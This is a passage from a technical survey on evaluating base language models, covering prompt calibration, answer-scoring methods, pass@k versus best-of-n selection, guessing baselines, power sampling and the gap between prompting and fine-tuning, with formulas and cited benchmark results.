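With four demonstrations in the prompt, the correction raised the largest GPT-3's average accuracy on a news classification task from 61.0% to 85.9% and cut the standard deviation across sets of demonstrations from 10.9 points to 1.3. The correction uses no labels beyond those in the prompt and changes only how the evaluator reads the model's probabilities, so the corrected score is still a lower bound on skill.

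Lu and colleagues found that scores still varied a good deal between demonstration orders after they applied the correction. *Batch Calibration* (2023) points out that "N/A" is not neutral in tasks that compare two texts, because two "N/A" texts match, which biases the model towards answering that one follows from the other. The bias also remains without demonstrations. In *Towards Informative Few-Shot Prompt with Maximum Information Gain for In-Context Learning* (2023), a model given a film-review template with no demonstrations assigned "positive" a probability of over 90% for an input with no content.

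The wording of a question can shift the cutoff in the same way. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text. It measured sensitivity, d′, which is the distance between the model's average scores for the two kinds of text in standard deviations, and the criterion, c, which is the distance of the cutoff from the neutral point. When the prompt said that 80% of the texts were by AI instead of 20%, the criterion of the base version of Qwen3 8B moved by 1.73 and its sensitivity by only 0.04. A change in the stated share is a good reason to move the cutoff. Without any such reason, swapping the order in which the question named the two answers moved the criterion by 0.54 and the sensitivity by 0.12.

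Under the usual assumption that the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, accuracy on equal numbers of each kind of text is

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right) + \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} + c\right)\right]$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A model with a sensitivity of 1 would score 69% with a neutral cutoff and 55% with a cutoff 1.73 away from it. An evaluator who saw only the 55% might conclude that the model could barely tell the texts apart.

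### Written answers, letters and full text

Some of a model's apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from how the evaluator marks its answers. Sclar and colleagues tested single format changes under two scoring rules. When the written answer had to begin with the expected text, 24% of the changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points, compared with 11% when they scored by comparing the probabilities of the valid answers. Under the first rule, accuracy was closely related to how often the model gave any valid answer at all. Many bad formats therefore probably affected the form of the answer more than the choice between answers.

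Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, also conclude that modern models are more robust to changes in the prompt template than earlier work suggested. They tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, with 12 templates. They attribute much of the reported sensitivity to rigid matching and to scoring by probability, both of which can miss a correct answer that is worded differently.

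On multiple-choice tests, whether one scores the answer letters or the full text of each answer can matter more than the choice of separator. Qian and colleagues found that full-text scoring usually suits small models better. In *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing base models, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tracked a 7-billion-parameter model's scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, during pretraining. The letter score stayed at chance until the model had seen about 400 billion tokens, although the full-text score was already rising. After that, the letter score overtook the full-text score.

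Full-text scoring can hide skill that letter scoring shows in a strong model. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with full text. Full-text scoring presents each option separately, so the model can't compare them, and an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense.

The two methods can therefore rank small models differently. StableLM2-1.6B's best MMLU score was 40.4%, with letters, while Falcon-7B's was 42.1%, with full text. Full-text scoring must put Falcon ahead, since StableLM scored no higher than 40.4% with either method. Letter scoring probably puts StableLM ahead, because weaker models that have not learned to answer with letters score close to chance. That ranking would mostly reflect which model had learned the letter format.

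OLMES requires the evaluator to score each model both ways and keep the better result. It also fixes five demonstrations for each test, the wording around the question, and the correction for answer length. It puts a space before each option letter so that the letter is the same token in the list and in the answer. Taking the better of two scores inflates the result through luck by about a point at most on a test of 1,000 questions, whereas using the wrong method can lower the score by 25 points.

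### Prompt effects in 2026

Work from autumn 2026 suggests that sensitivity to the prompt has shrunk for some models and tests but remains. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) fine-tuned four base models with up to 8 billion parameters, using several methods meant to reduce this sensitivity. They tested the models on 11 datasets, each with several templates that differed in wording and structure. After every kind of training, the gap between the best and worst template was still 40–57% of performance.

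They also tested the base models with four demonstrations and no training. Qwen3-8B averaged 0.660 across all templates but only 0.469 with the worst template for each dataset. These scores use ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. A correct answer in different words can score low, so some of the gap may be the kind of scoring effect that Hua and colleagues describe.

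Training on varied templates helped, but the templates' weight updates partly conflicted. Sadrieh and Štefánik compared the updates from different templates for the same example and found that they had opposite signs for 57–64% of the weights.

The prompt can also matter as much as the choice of model. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026), models labelled texts by more than a thousand criteria, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. To compare base and post-trained models fairly, the researchers gave both the same scaffold of six worked examples followed by the new text. Moving a post-trained model from its usual chat format to this scaffold changed its labels about as much as switching to a neighbouring model did.

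The shared scaffold reversed the ranking of two models. On an index of general ability, the post-trained Qwen2.5-14B scored 2.00 in chat format and the 7B version scored 1.66. In the shared scaffold, the 14B model fell to 1.61 and the 7B model rose to 2.03.

### Best prompt, average prompt and shared prompt

A wide spread between prompts does not make the lower bound uncertain by the same amount. If e_1 to e_K are K prompts within budget B, their true scores satisfy

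$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} V(e_i) \;\le\; \max_i V(e_i) \;\le\; S_B$$

The three prompts in the earlier example have true scores of 48%, 55% and 63%. Their average is about 55%, but the two worse prompts don't weaken the lower bound of 63%. A better prompt would raise the bound, if the evaluator chose that prompt fairly.

The average is also a valid lower bound, but it mainly estimates the score someone would get by picking one of these prompts at random. That may be closer to the experience of a user who has no labelled questions to test prompts on. The average also depends on which prompts the evaluator includes, since adding ten poor ones would lower it without changing the model's skill. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores over plausible formats, which shows users how much a reasonable choice of format could lower the score.

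Comparing models is harder because a prompt used for all of them may suit one much better than another. Sclar and colleagues found that when either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one format, the other led by at least 2 points with a different format 14% of the time. In most of these reversals, both results were statistically significant, so a larger test set would not have prevented them. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which compared templates for training, the best single template for a dataset was the same across models only about 30% of the time.

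A shared prompt can also distort the measured effect of post-training. Wang and colleagues tested an RL-trained version of Olmo-3-32B on MATH-500. It scored 89.7% with the zero-shot prompt used in its training and 54.3% with a different zero-shot prompt. Starting its answers with a fixed opening raised the second score to 92.4%. An evaluator who compared this model with its base version using only the second prompt could easily conclude that RL had improved the model much less than it had.

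Someone who has to use one fixed prompt can reasonably compare models on that prompt. To compare skill, an evaluator would do better to search for a separate prompt for each model, using the same number of candidate prompts and labelled questions, and then test each model with its best prompt on new questions. Even then, each score is only a lower bound. If one model scores 63% and the other 58%, the second may still have more skill, because the search may have missed a better prompt for it.

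## Sampling many answers and keeping the best

Even with a good prompt, a base model that samples its answers gets the same question right on some attempts and wrong on others. An evaluator can raise the model's score without changing the prompt or the weights by sampling many answers and keeping one. The gain depends heavily on how the evaluator chooses that answer.

### Two scores for the same samples

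In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers, a selector picks one, and an evaluator grades only that one. A related measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. It doesn't require a way to identify the correct answer.

The two scores are equal if the selector keeps a correct answer whenever there is one. If the selector can err, then

$$\text{best-of-}n = \text{pass@}n \times P(\text{selector keeps a correct answer} \mid \text{at least one is correct})$$

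Suppose 100 samples include a correct answer on 80% of questions, and the selector finds it on half of those. Pass@100 is 80%, but the best-of-100 score is 40%. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) calls the 80% figure "coverage" and uses "precision" for how often the selector can pick out correct samples.

Pass@k is therefore the highest score any selector could get by choosing from those k samples. It is a lower bound on skill only if the budget includes a selector that picks a correct sample whenever there is one.

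### Deriving and estimating pass@k

If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then all k samples are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. So

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that is right on 10% of its attempts at a question has a pass@5 of 41% and a pass@44 of 99%.

On a test with many questions, the evaluator has to apply the formula to each question and then average the results, because averaging p first would give a different answer. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two imaginary models that are both right on half of all attempts. Model A has a 50% chance of solving each question, while model B always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. With ten samples per question, A's pass@10 is 99.9% and B's is still 50%.

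In practice the evaluator doesn't know p. Drawing exactly k samples and checking whether any is correct gives an unbiased estimate, but a noisy one. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead drew a larger number n, counted the c correct ones, and used the estimator that later work adopted:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

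The denominator counts the ways to pick k samples out of n, and the numerator counts the ways that include no correct sample. Any k of the n samples are independent attempts, so each group of k fails with probability (1 − p)^k. The expected share of failing groups is therefore also (1 − p)^k, which makes the estimator unbiased.

Suppose 2 of 20 samples are correct and the evaluator wants pass@5. There are 15,504 ways to pick five samples from 20 and 8,568 ways to pick five from the 18 wrong ones, so the estimate is

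$$1 - \frac{8568}{15504} \approx 0.447$$

Substituting the observed success rate of 0.1 into the first formula gives 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.410. This plug-in estimate is too low on average because it effectively draws from the 20 samples with replacement, so the same wrong answer can come up twice. Chen and colleagues found that the estimate is still too low even when n is more than five times k. An underestimate is harmless in a lower bound, but the bias shrinks as n grows, so a model can look better only because the evaluator drew more samples from it.

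Estimates for single questions remain rough. If p is 1%, the true pass@100 is 63%, but 200 samples will include no correct answer 13% of the time, and the estimate will then be zero. These errors largely average out over a test with many questions.

The temperature should also be chosen for each k. For a model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8, since varied answers help when only one of them has to be right. An evaluator who uses the best temperature for pass@1 to measure pass@100 will underestimate the model.

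### How much of pass@k a selector recovers

Chen and colleagues mainly tested Codex, a family of GPT models that OpenAI had trained further on public Python code. They also ran two open base models on HumanEval, whose problems come with unit tests. GPT-J solved 11.6% of the problems with one sample and 27.7% with 100. The largest GPT-Neo model went from 6.4% to 21.4%.

The same tests were used to select and grade the samples, so these are pass@k scores. A programmer often has only a few examples of what a program should do. Chen and colleagues came closer to that situation with APPS, a set of programming problems that each include three example inputs and outputs. They drew 1,000 programs per problem from the 12-billion-parameter Codex, discarded those that failed the three examples, and graded one of the rest. On introductory problems, this raised the success rate from 4.1% for a single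 unfiltered program to 22.8%. A perfect selector would have reached 25.0%, the share of problems for which at least one of the 1,000 programs was correct, so filtering with three examples gave most of the possible improvement.

Selecting answers by the model's own probabilities works much less well than selecting them with tests. A version of Codex fine-tuned on complete functions solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample, and 77.5% with 100 samples and the tests used to select among them. Selecting the sample with the highest average log-probability per token gave 44.5%. Using the total log-probability instead could be slightly worse than choosing at random, perhaps because the total favours short programs.

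School mathematics has no unit tests, so in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model to choose among sampled solutions. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the 7,500 training problems in GSM8K, a dataset the paper introduced, then sampled 100 solutions to each problem and labelled every solution by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict those labels. At test time, they sampled 100 new solutions to each problem and kept the one the verifier scored highest. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

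The 6-billion-parameter model's results improved up to about 400 samples and then got worse, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Taking a vote among several high-scoring solutions reduced the problem. Voting worked best among the top 3 to 5 solutions with 100 samples, and among about the top 30 with 3,200.

Cobbe and colleagues had fine-tuned the model that wrote the solutions, so these scores are not lower bounds on base GPT-3's skill. The verifier had also learned from 750,000 labelled solutions. But it probably didn't solve the test problems itself, since a large model with a small verifier did much better than a small model with a large verifier. The researchers suspect the verifier relied on fairly coarse signs of quality.

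Majority voting keeps the most common final answer and needs no training or tests. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that its accuracy converges to a limit as the number of samples grows, and shows that this limit depends only on how the model distributes its probability over answers. With enough samples, the most common answer will be the one with the highest probability under the model. If the correct answer has a probability of 30% and no wrong answer exceeds 20%, voting over many samples will almost always be right. If one wrong answer has a probability of 40% instead, voting will almost always be wrong, even though nearly every large batch contains the correct answer.

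Agreement among samples is useful only if errors are scattered across different wrong answers. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) measured how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one comparison of 8-billion-parameter models, the score was 0.952 without written-out reasoning and 0.918 with it, so agreement was still a good guide, though slightly less so with reasoning. The score was lower with reasoning in all four comparisons.

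Brown, Juravsky and colleagues showed how much the gap between pass@k and best-of-n can widen with more samples. They drew 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model, to each of 128 problems from MATH, the larger collection that MATH-500 comes from. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They also tried choosing answers by majority vote, by a reward model (a scorer trained on human preferences), and by a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4%. On many problems, at most 1% of the answers were correct, too few to win a vote and evidently too few for the reward model to find.

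| Selector | Model and test | Samples | Kept answer correct | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | Fine-tuned Codex, HumanEval | 100 | 44.5% | 77.5% |
| Three worked examples | Codex, introductory APPS | 1,000 | 22.8% | 25.0% |
| Vote or reward model | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 10,000 | 41.4% | 98.4% |

None of these three models is a base model, but the same problem arises with any model that produces correct answers rarely.

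### Letting a base model's own likelihood guide the writing

Codex gained little from ranking its finished answers by its own probabilities. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) used a base model's probabilities while the answer was being written, and gained more. Its method, power sampling, aims to produce each complete answer y with probability proportional to p(y)^α, where p(y) is the base model's probability of y and α is usually 4. With α = 4, an answer that is twice as probable as another under the base model becomes 16 times as probable.

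This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time without looking ahead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that opening A leads to a single solution with probability 0.4, and opening B leads to three solutions with probability 0.2 each. Sampling at a temperature of 1/4 compares the openings' total probabilities, 0.4 and 0.6, and chooses A only 16% of the time:

$$\frac{0.4^4}{0.4^4 + 0.6^4} \approx 0.16$$

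Power sampling compares complete solutions and chooses A 84% of the time:

$$\frac{0.4^4}{0.4^4 + 3 \times 0.2^4} \approx 0.84$$

Nobody can calculate these probabilities for every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate them with a standard statistical technique called Metropolis–Hastings. The model first writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random point in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. It replaces the old version y with the new version y′ with probability

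$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(y')^{\alpha}\; q(y \mid y')}{p(y)^{\alpha}\; q(y' \mid y)}\right\}$$

where q(y′ | y) is the probability of producing y′ by rewriting y. The program does this ten times, adds another block, and continues until the answer is complete. It never consults an answer key, and it returns a single answer.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with four options.

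| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% |
| Power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% |
| RL on mathematics problems | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |

Power sampling came close to RL in mathematics and beat it on code, which the RL training had not covered. But low temperature alone accounted for 13 of the 21 points that power sampling gained on MATH-500, and on GPQA power sampling and low temperature differed by about three questions out of 198.

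As with other Qwen scores on MATH-500, memorisation may account for some of the improvement. Power sampling would favour a memorised solution because the model assigns it high probability. Karan and Du also compared values of α on MATH-500 itself, but this probably didn't inflate the score much, since accuracy changed little for α above 2.

Power sampling generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The main comparison leaves out a majority vote over nine ordinary answers, which would have used about as many tokens. Even so, memorisation aside, the score is a valid lower bound for someone with that much compute, because all the information comes from the model. With the mathematical version of Qwen, pass@k was higher under power sampling than under ordinary sampling until the two converged at large k. Power sampling seems mainly to have made correct solutions more frequent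 on problems the model could already sometimes solve.

Later work reduced the computation the method needs. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops many partial answers in parallel, and matched or beat Karan and Du's sampler in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark while running 7 to 40 times as fast. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) rewrites from places where the model's uncertainty about the next token is high, instead of from random places. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) skips the rewriting for blocks where this uncertainty is low.

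Power sampling has helped less on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested it on AIME problems with Qwen3-4B-Base. On the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, it scored 10.0%, the same as standard sampling at a temperature of 0.6 and slightly below the 11.1% from greedy decoding. On the 30 problems from 2025, it scored 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for standard sampling and 13.3% for greedy decoding. The share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. A repeated phrase is easy to predict, so sampling that favours probable text may also favour repetition. A variant that rewrote only at selected points left single-attempt accuracy almost unchanged but lowered pass@16 from 30.0% to 24.2%.

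### When the selector supplies the answer

The selectors with the highest scores use outside information, and an answer key uses the most. Consider a program that answers four-option questions by picking letters at random. It has no skill at all, but the chance that 16 picks include the right letter is

$$1 - 0.75^{16} \approx 0.99$$

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picks one of these 1,000 numbers at random is right once in 1,000 attempts, but its pass@1,024 is about 64%:

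$$1 - 0.999^{1024} \approx 0.64$$

The table gives the pass@k of a blind guesser for several numbers of possible answers.

| Possible answers | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 128 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 42% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 12% | 64% |

The middle row corresponds to a real case, in which Dragoi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 samples per problem, the model's pass@k reached 100%, but blind guessing would also have reached 100% with that many samples.

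Information theory puts a limit on how much a selector can add. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities, and each further bit doubles the number of possibilities. A selector that keeps one of n samples can only indicate a position from 1 to n, so its choice carries at most log₂ n bits. The formula for pass@k leads to the same limit, because

$$1 - (1-p)^n \le np$$

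Selection can therefore multiply the chance of success by at most n, which is log₂ n doublings.

Specifying one of 1,000 equally likely answers takes about 9.97 bits. Using the answer key to choose among 1,024 samples can supply 10 bits, which is enough to specify the whole answer. The blind guesser scores only 64% because many of its guesses are repeats.

A program usually takes far more information to specify than choosing among samples can supply. Suppose a correct function is 30 tokens long and each token comes from a vocabulary of 50,000. Specifying that exact sequence takes 30 × log₂ 50,000, or about 468 bits. If 10¹⁸ different sequences would pass the tests, specifying one that passes takes about 60 fewer bits, or 408. Choosing among 1,024 samples supplies at most 10 of those, so the model must have supplied nearly all the rest. Much of that information is general knowledge of Python,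 though, so if a common function passes weak tests for an easy problem, that might not show that the model understood the problem.

This difference may explain a contrast in the results of Brown, Juravsky and colleagues. Pythia-160M, a very small base model, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one sample and 57% with 10,000. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, no Pythia model solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts. The researchers suggest that Pythia's training text contained less code than the other models' did. Guessing is another likely reason, since many MATH answers are small whole numbers and a correct program is much harder to produce by chance.

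Drawing many samples also magnifies the selector's mistakes. One GSM8K problem in the study had a wrong answer in the key. Llama-3-8B-Instruct sometimes gave that wrong answer and received credit for it, while the 70B version received no credit because it never gave that answer in 10,000 attempts.

Unit tests have similar faults. In SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of the software repair tasks, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could give different results for the same code, so repeated attempts could pass by luck. In CodeContests, the tests rejected some supposedly correct solutions to 35 of the 122 problems the researchers checked. Rejecting correct solutions lowers the score, so it is still a valid lower bound on the model's skill, but lucky passes can raise the score above that skill.

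### Separating skill from guessing

The simplest correction is to subtract what a guesser would have scored. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share K of the questions and guesses on the rest. If b_k is a guesser's pass@k, then

$$\text{pass@}k = K + (1-K)\,b_k \quad\Rightarrow\quad K = \frac{\text{pass@}k - b_k}{1 - b_k}$$

This is the usual correction for chance, applied to k attempts instead of one. It works poorly when b_k is close to 1. For four-option questions at k = 16, the denominator is about 0.01, so an error of 0.5 percentage points in pass@16 becomes an error of about 50 points in K. For AIME problems at k = 1,024, the correction multiplies errors by only 2.8.

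The formula also assumes that all possible answers are equally likely guesses. A language model guesses 2 or 12 more often than 837, and 2 and 12 may also be correct more often. An evaluator could estimate a more realistic baseline by grading the model's answers to one problem against the correct answer to a different problem of the same type.

A smaller k also reduces guessing. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values from 2 to 32 because a very large k gives flawed reasoning more chances to hit the right answer. How well this works depends on the type of question. At k = 32, a blind guesser would pass 3% of AIME problems but almost every four-option question. Even at k = 2, it would pass 44% of four-option questions.

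*INFUSER* (2026) leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k results because lucky guesses can raise the scores, though it keeps AIME, where blind guessing would score 12% at the paper's largest k, 128. Guessing is almost irrelevant for mathematical proofs written for a proof checker such as Lean, because the checker examines every step.

For ordinary mathematics problems, an evaluator can check the reasoning as well as the answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for chain of thought), which counts a sample only if its final answer is right and its reasoning is accurate and complete. They argue that base models often reach correct answers through faulty or incomplete reasoning, which matters when comparing them with RL-trained models at large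 k. Checking so many solutions by hand would be impractical, so they used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model as the judge and confirmed its reliability with manual checks.

The judge is part of the selector, and its mistakes also accumulate. Suppose a model reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning in 1% of its samples, and the judge accepts one in ten of those. Then 0.1% of samples are false successes, and the chance of at least one in 1,024 samples is again 64%. A judge that looks accurate on individual solutions can therefore inflate the score at large k.

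How often the reasoning is faulty seems to depend on the test and the model. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues graded 105 solutions in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had reached the listed answer to a GSM8K problem, and found valid reasoning in 96 of them. Three of the other nine came from the problem whose listed answer was wrong. Excluding that problem, 11 of 12 solutions were valid in the hardest group, which the model solved in at most 10% of its attempts. This is good evidence that the model was seldom guessing, but the model was post-trained, the problems were fairly easy, and the hardest group contained only five of them.

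Qu recommends checking the reasoning in a random subset of a base model's successes and reporting the estimated rate of false ones. The subset should include plenty of rarely solved problems. If guesses are right 0.1% of the time, they make up 0.2% of the correct answers to a problem the model solves half the time, but they could make up all of the correct answers to one it solves once in 1,000 attempts. Such rarely solved problems account for most of the increase in pass@k at large k.

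Requiring repeated success avoids the need for a judge. Dragoi and colleagues define Cover@τ as the share of questions on which at least a fraction τ of the samples are correct. If G(τ) stands for this share, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\, G(\tau)\, d\tau$$

Pass@k is therefore a weighted average of Cover@τ over all success-rate thresholds τ. At k = 1, every threshold has the same weight. At k = 256, 92% of the weight falls on thresholds below 1%. A model that guesses uniformly among 1,000 possible answers has a high pass@k when k is large, but its Cover@τ is zero for any τ above 0.1%. On four-option questions, τ has to be well above 25% to exclude guessing.

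### Solving a problem sometimes and solving it reliably

Saying that a model "can do" a task may mean that it solves the task sometimes or reliably. The difference can be large. On five types of mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 14.9% of the problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1.1% in at least four-fifths of them. On a set of integration problems, the corresponding figures were 55.7% and 39.7%. Qin and colleagues used an even stricter standard, counting the software tasks that a base model solved in all eight attempts.

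An evaluator can also report how the questions are spread between these extremes. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) sorts problems by how often a base model solves them. Problems solved in more than 60% of attempts count as easy, and those solved in 10–60% count as reachable. Problems solved less often form a boundary group if 256 samples have more than a 40% chance of including a correct answer, which requires a success rate of at least about 0.2%. Zhou treats the rest as out of reach. Zhou groups the problems using one set of samples and scores the model using another, so that a lucky sample can't affect both.

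The measures support different claims about a model:

| Measure | What the user needs | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@k where guessing is easy | An answer key | Neither meaning |
| Pass@k where guessing is hard | A way to recognise a solution | Producing a solution sometimes |
| Single-sample accuracy | Nothing extra | An average rate of success, which may hide unreliable answers |
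| Best-of-n with tests or a proof checker | The same tests or checker | Reliable solutions for users who have that selector |
| Majority vote | More computation | Reliable answers where the correct one is the most common |
| Cover@τ with τ near 1 | Nothing extra | Producing a solution reliably |

Someone who can easily test each answer may need the model to succeed only occasionally. For example, an attacker with a copy of the target software can run every attempt and keep the one that works, so pass@k on a suitable task is a realistic lower bound for the attacker. A student who asks Llama-3-8B-Instruct for help with a MATH problem has no such way to check the answers. The model solved 98.4% of the problems at least once in 10,000 attempts, but the student could expect a success rate closer to the 41% that voting or a reward model achieved.

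## How large the gap to fine-tuned performance is

Fine-tuning a base model on a task usually raises its score on that task. In published comparisons, the results range from fine-tuned models scoring 49 points higher than prompted ones to prompted models scoring higher. The results vary partly because the tasks differ and partly because some comparisons gave one side a better model, more examples or more effort from the researchers.

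### What makes a comparison fair

Let A(θ₀, e) be a base model's accuracy with prompt e, and A(θₙ) the accuracy of the same model after fine-tuning on n examples. The gap is

$$\text{gap}(n, e) = A(\theta_n) - A(\theta_0, e)$$

The gap between prompted and fine-tuned accuracy depends on the number of training examples and the prompt, so a reported gap means little without these details. Both accuracies also have to come from the same base model and the same test questions, marked in the same way, and the researchers need to put comparable effort into the prompt and the training.

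Many comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning use a different model for each method. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) point out in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* that researchers had often compared prompted GPT-3 with a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, which is 500 times smaller. The WiC result in which BERT-Large beat GPT-3 has the same problem.

Putting unequal effort into prompting and fine-tuning can bias a comparison towards either method. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, looked at why earlier studies had reached opposite conclusions. Some studies that favoured fine-tuning had used models of different sizes or unequal numbers of examples. Some that favoured prompting had fine-tuned for only one to five passes through the data.

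Researchers who fine-tune a model also tend to test several checkpoints and keep the best. If they choose the checkpoint using the same questions they report its score on, that score benefits from luck, just as the score of the best of many prompts does.

### GPT-3 on MNLI and RTE

Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3, but Hu, Shen and colleagues did in *LoRA* (2021). The paper introduced a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones, and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, GPT-3 scored 40.6% with demonstrations and 89.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. On RTE, a smaller test of whether one text implies another, the scores were 69.0% and 85.4%.

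The MNLI prompt contained six demonstrations, two for each answer, while fine-tuning used about 392,000 examples. Guessing would score 33%, so GPT-3 could barely do the task with that prompt. Hu and colleagues took the few-shot RTE score from Brown and colleagues, so the two RTE scores may not come from the same questions. They also reported the best validation score from each training run, which slightly favours fine-tuning.

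A better prompt may remove most of the MNLI gap. Mosbach and colleagues cite a few-shot GPT-3 score of 77.6% from a study by Si and colleagues. The table compares both prompted scores with scores from fine-tuning on different amounts of data.

| Training examples | Fine-tuned score | Gap to the 40.6% prompt | Gap to the 77.6% prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60.2% | 19.6 | −17.4 |
| 1,000 | 85.8% | 45.2 | 8.2 |
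| 10,000 | 88.9% | 48.3 | 11.3 |
| 392,000 | 89.5% | 48.9 | 11.9 |

The last column is less certain because the list doesn't specify which version of GPT-3 scored 77.6%. By 2023 OpenAI offered several, some of them post-trained. If the score came from the base model, about three quarters of the 49-point gap came from a poor prompt, and a good prompt beat fine-tuning on 100 examples by 17 points.

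The fine-tuned score also depends on the method. With 100 examples, the less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning reached 63.8%, about 4 points more than ordinary fine-tuning. Training artificial tokens placed around the input, with the original weights frozen, reached 37.6%, worse than the six-demonstration prompt.

### PaLM on eight language tasks

In *Towards Better Few-Shot and Finetuning Performance with Forgetful Causal Language Models*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2022) trained their own 8-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM and fine-tuned it on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks. Its average score was 61.6% zero-shot and 80.7% after fine-tuning, a gap of 19 points. On WiC, one of the eight tasks, it scored 51.3% zero-shot and 75.2% after fine-tuning, a gap of 24 points. The paper also lists zero-shot scores for Google's original PaLM of the same size, which averaged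 63.9% and scored 47% on WiC, but these can't be used to measure the gap because they come from a different model, trained on more than four times as much text.

The average combines very different results:

| Task | What the model has to do | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | Judge whether a text implies a statement | 50.0 | 94.6 | 44.6 |
| MultiRC | Judge proposed answers about a paragraph | 40.4 | 81.0 | 40.6 |
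| BoolQ | Answer yes or no about a passage | 52.0 | 83.7 | 31.7 |
| RTE | Judge whether one text implies another | 53.4 | 80.0 | 26.6 |
| WiC | Judge whether a word has the same sense twice | 51.3 | 75.2 | 23.9 |
| WSC | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 78.3 | 80.1 | 1.8 |
| COPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect | 82.0 | 80.0 | −2.0 |
| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing name in a news story | 85.5 | 71.2 | −14.3 |

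Fine-tuning helped most on tasks where the answer is a judgement such as "yes" or "no". It helped little, or lowered performance, where the answer is a piece of text that fits the passage, which is close to what a model learns to predict in pretraining. The drop on ReCoRD may be partly due to a difference in scoring, or to the researchers fine-tuning one model on all eight tasks together.

Putting five demonstrations in the prompt did not narrow the gap, as the eight scores then average about 61%. However, the average gap of 19 points is probably larger than a fairer comparison would find, because the researchers did not search for better prompts and reported fine-tuning's highest validation score on each task.

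Two other models from the same study averaged 64.0% and 63.9% zero-shot, but 83.1% and 87.8% after fine-tuning. The first was pretrained to predict each token with up to 15% of the earlier tokens hidden. The second was pretrained the same way but also saw each text twice in a row, so on the second pass it could use words from later in the text. An evaluator therefore can't estimate a fine-tuned score by adding a fixed number of points to a zero-shot one.

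### The same 16 examples for both methods

Mosbach and colleagues separated the effect of the method from the effect of having more data. Using seven OPT base models, they gave each method 16 examples, as demonstrations in the prompt or as training data for 40 passes of fine-tuning. They repeated this with ten different sets of examples, and simplified MNLI to two answers by dropping the pairs in which the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second. The table shows how many points higher fine-tuning scored than prompting.

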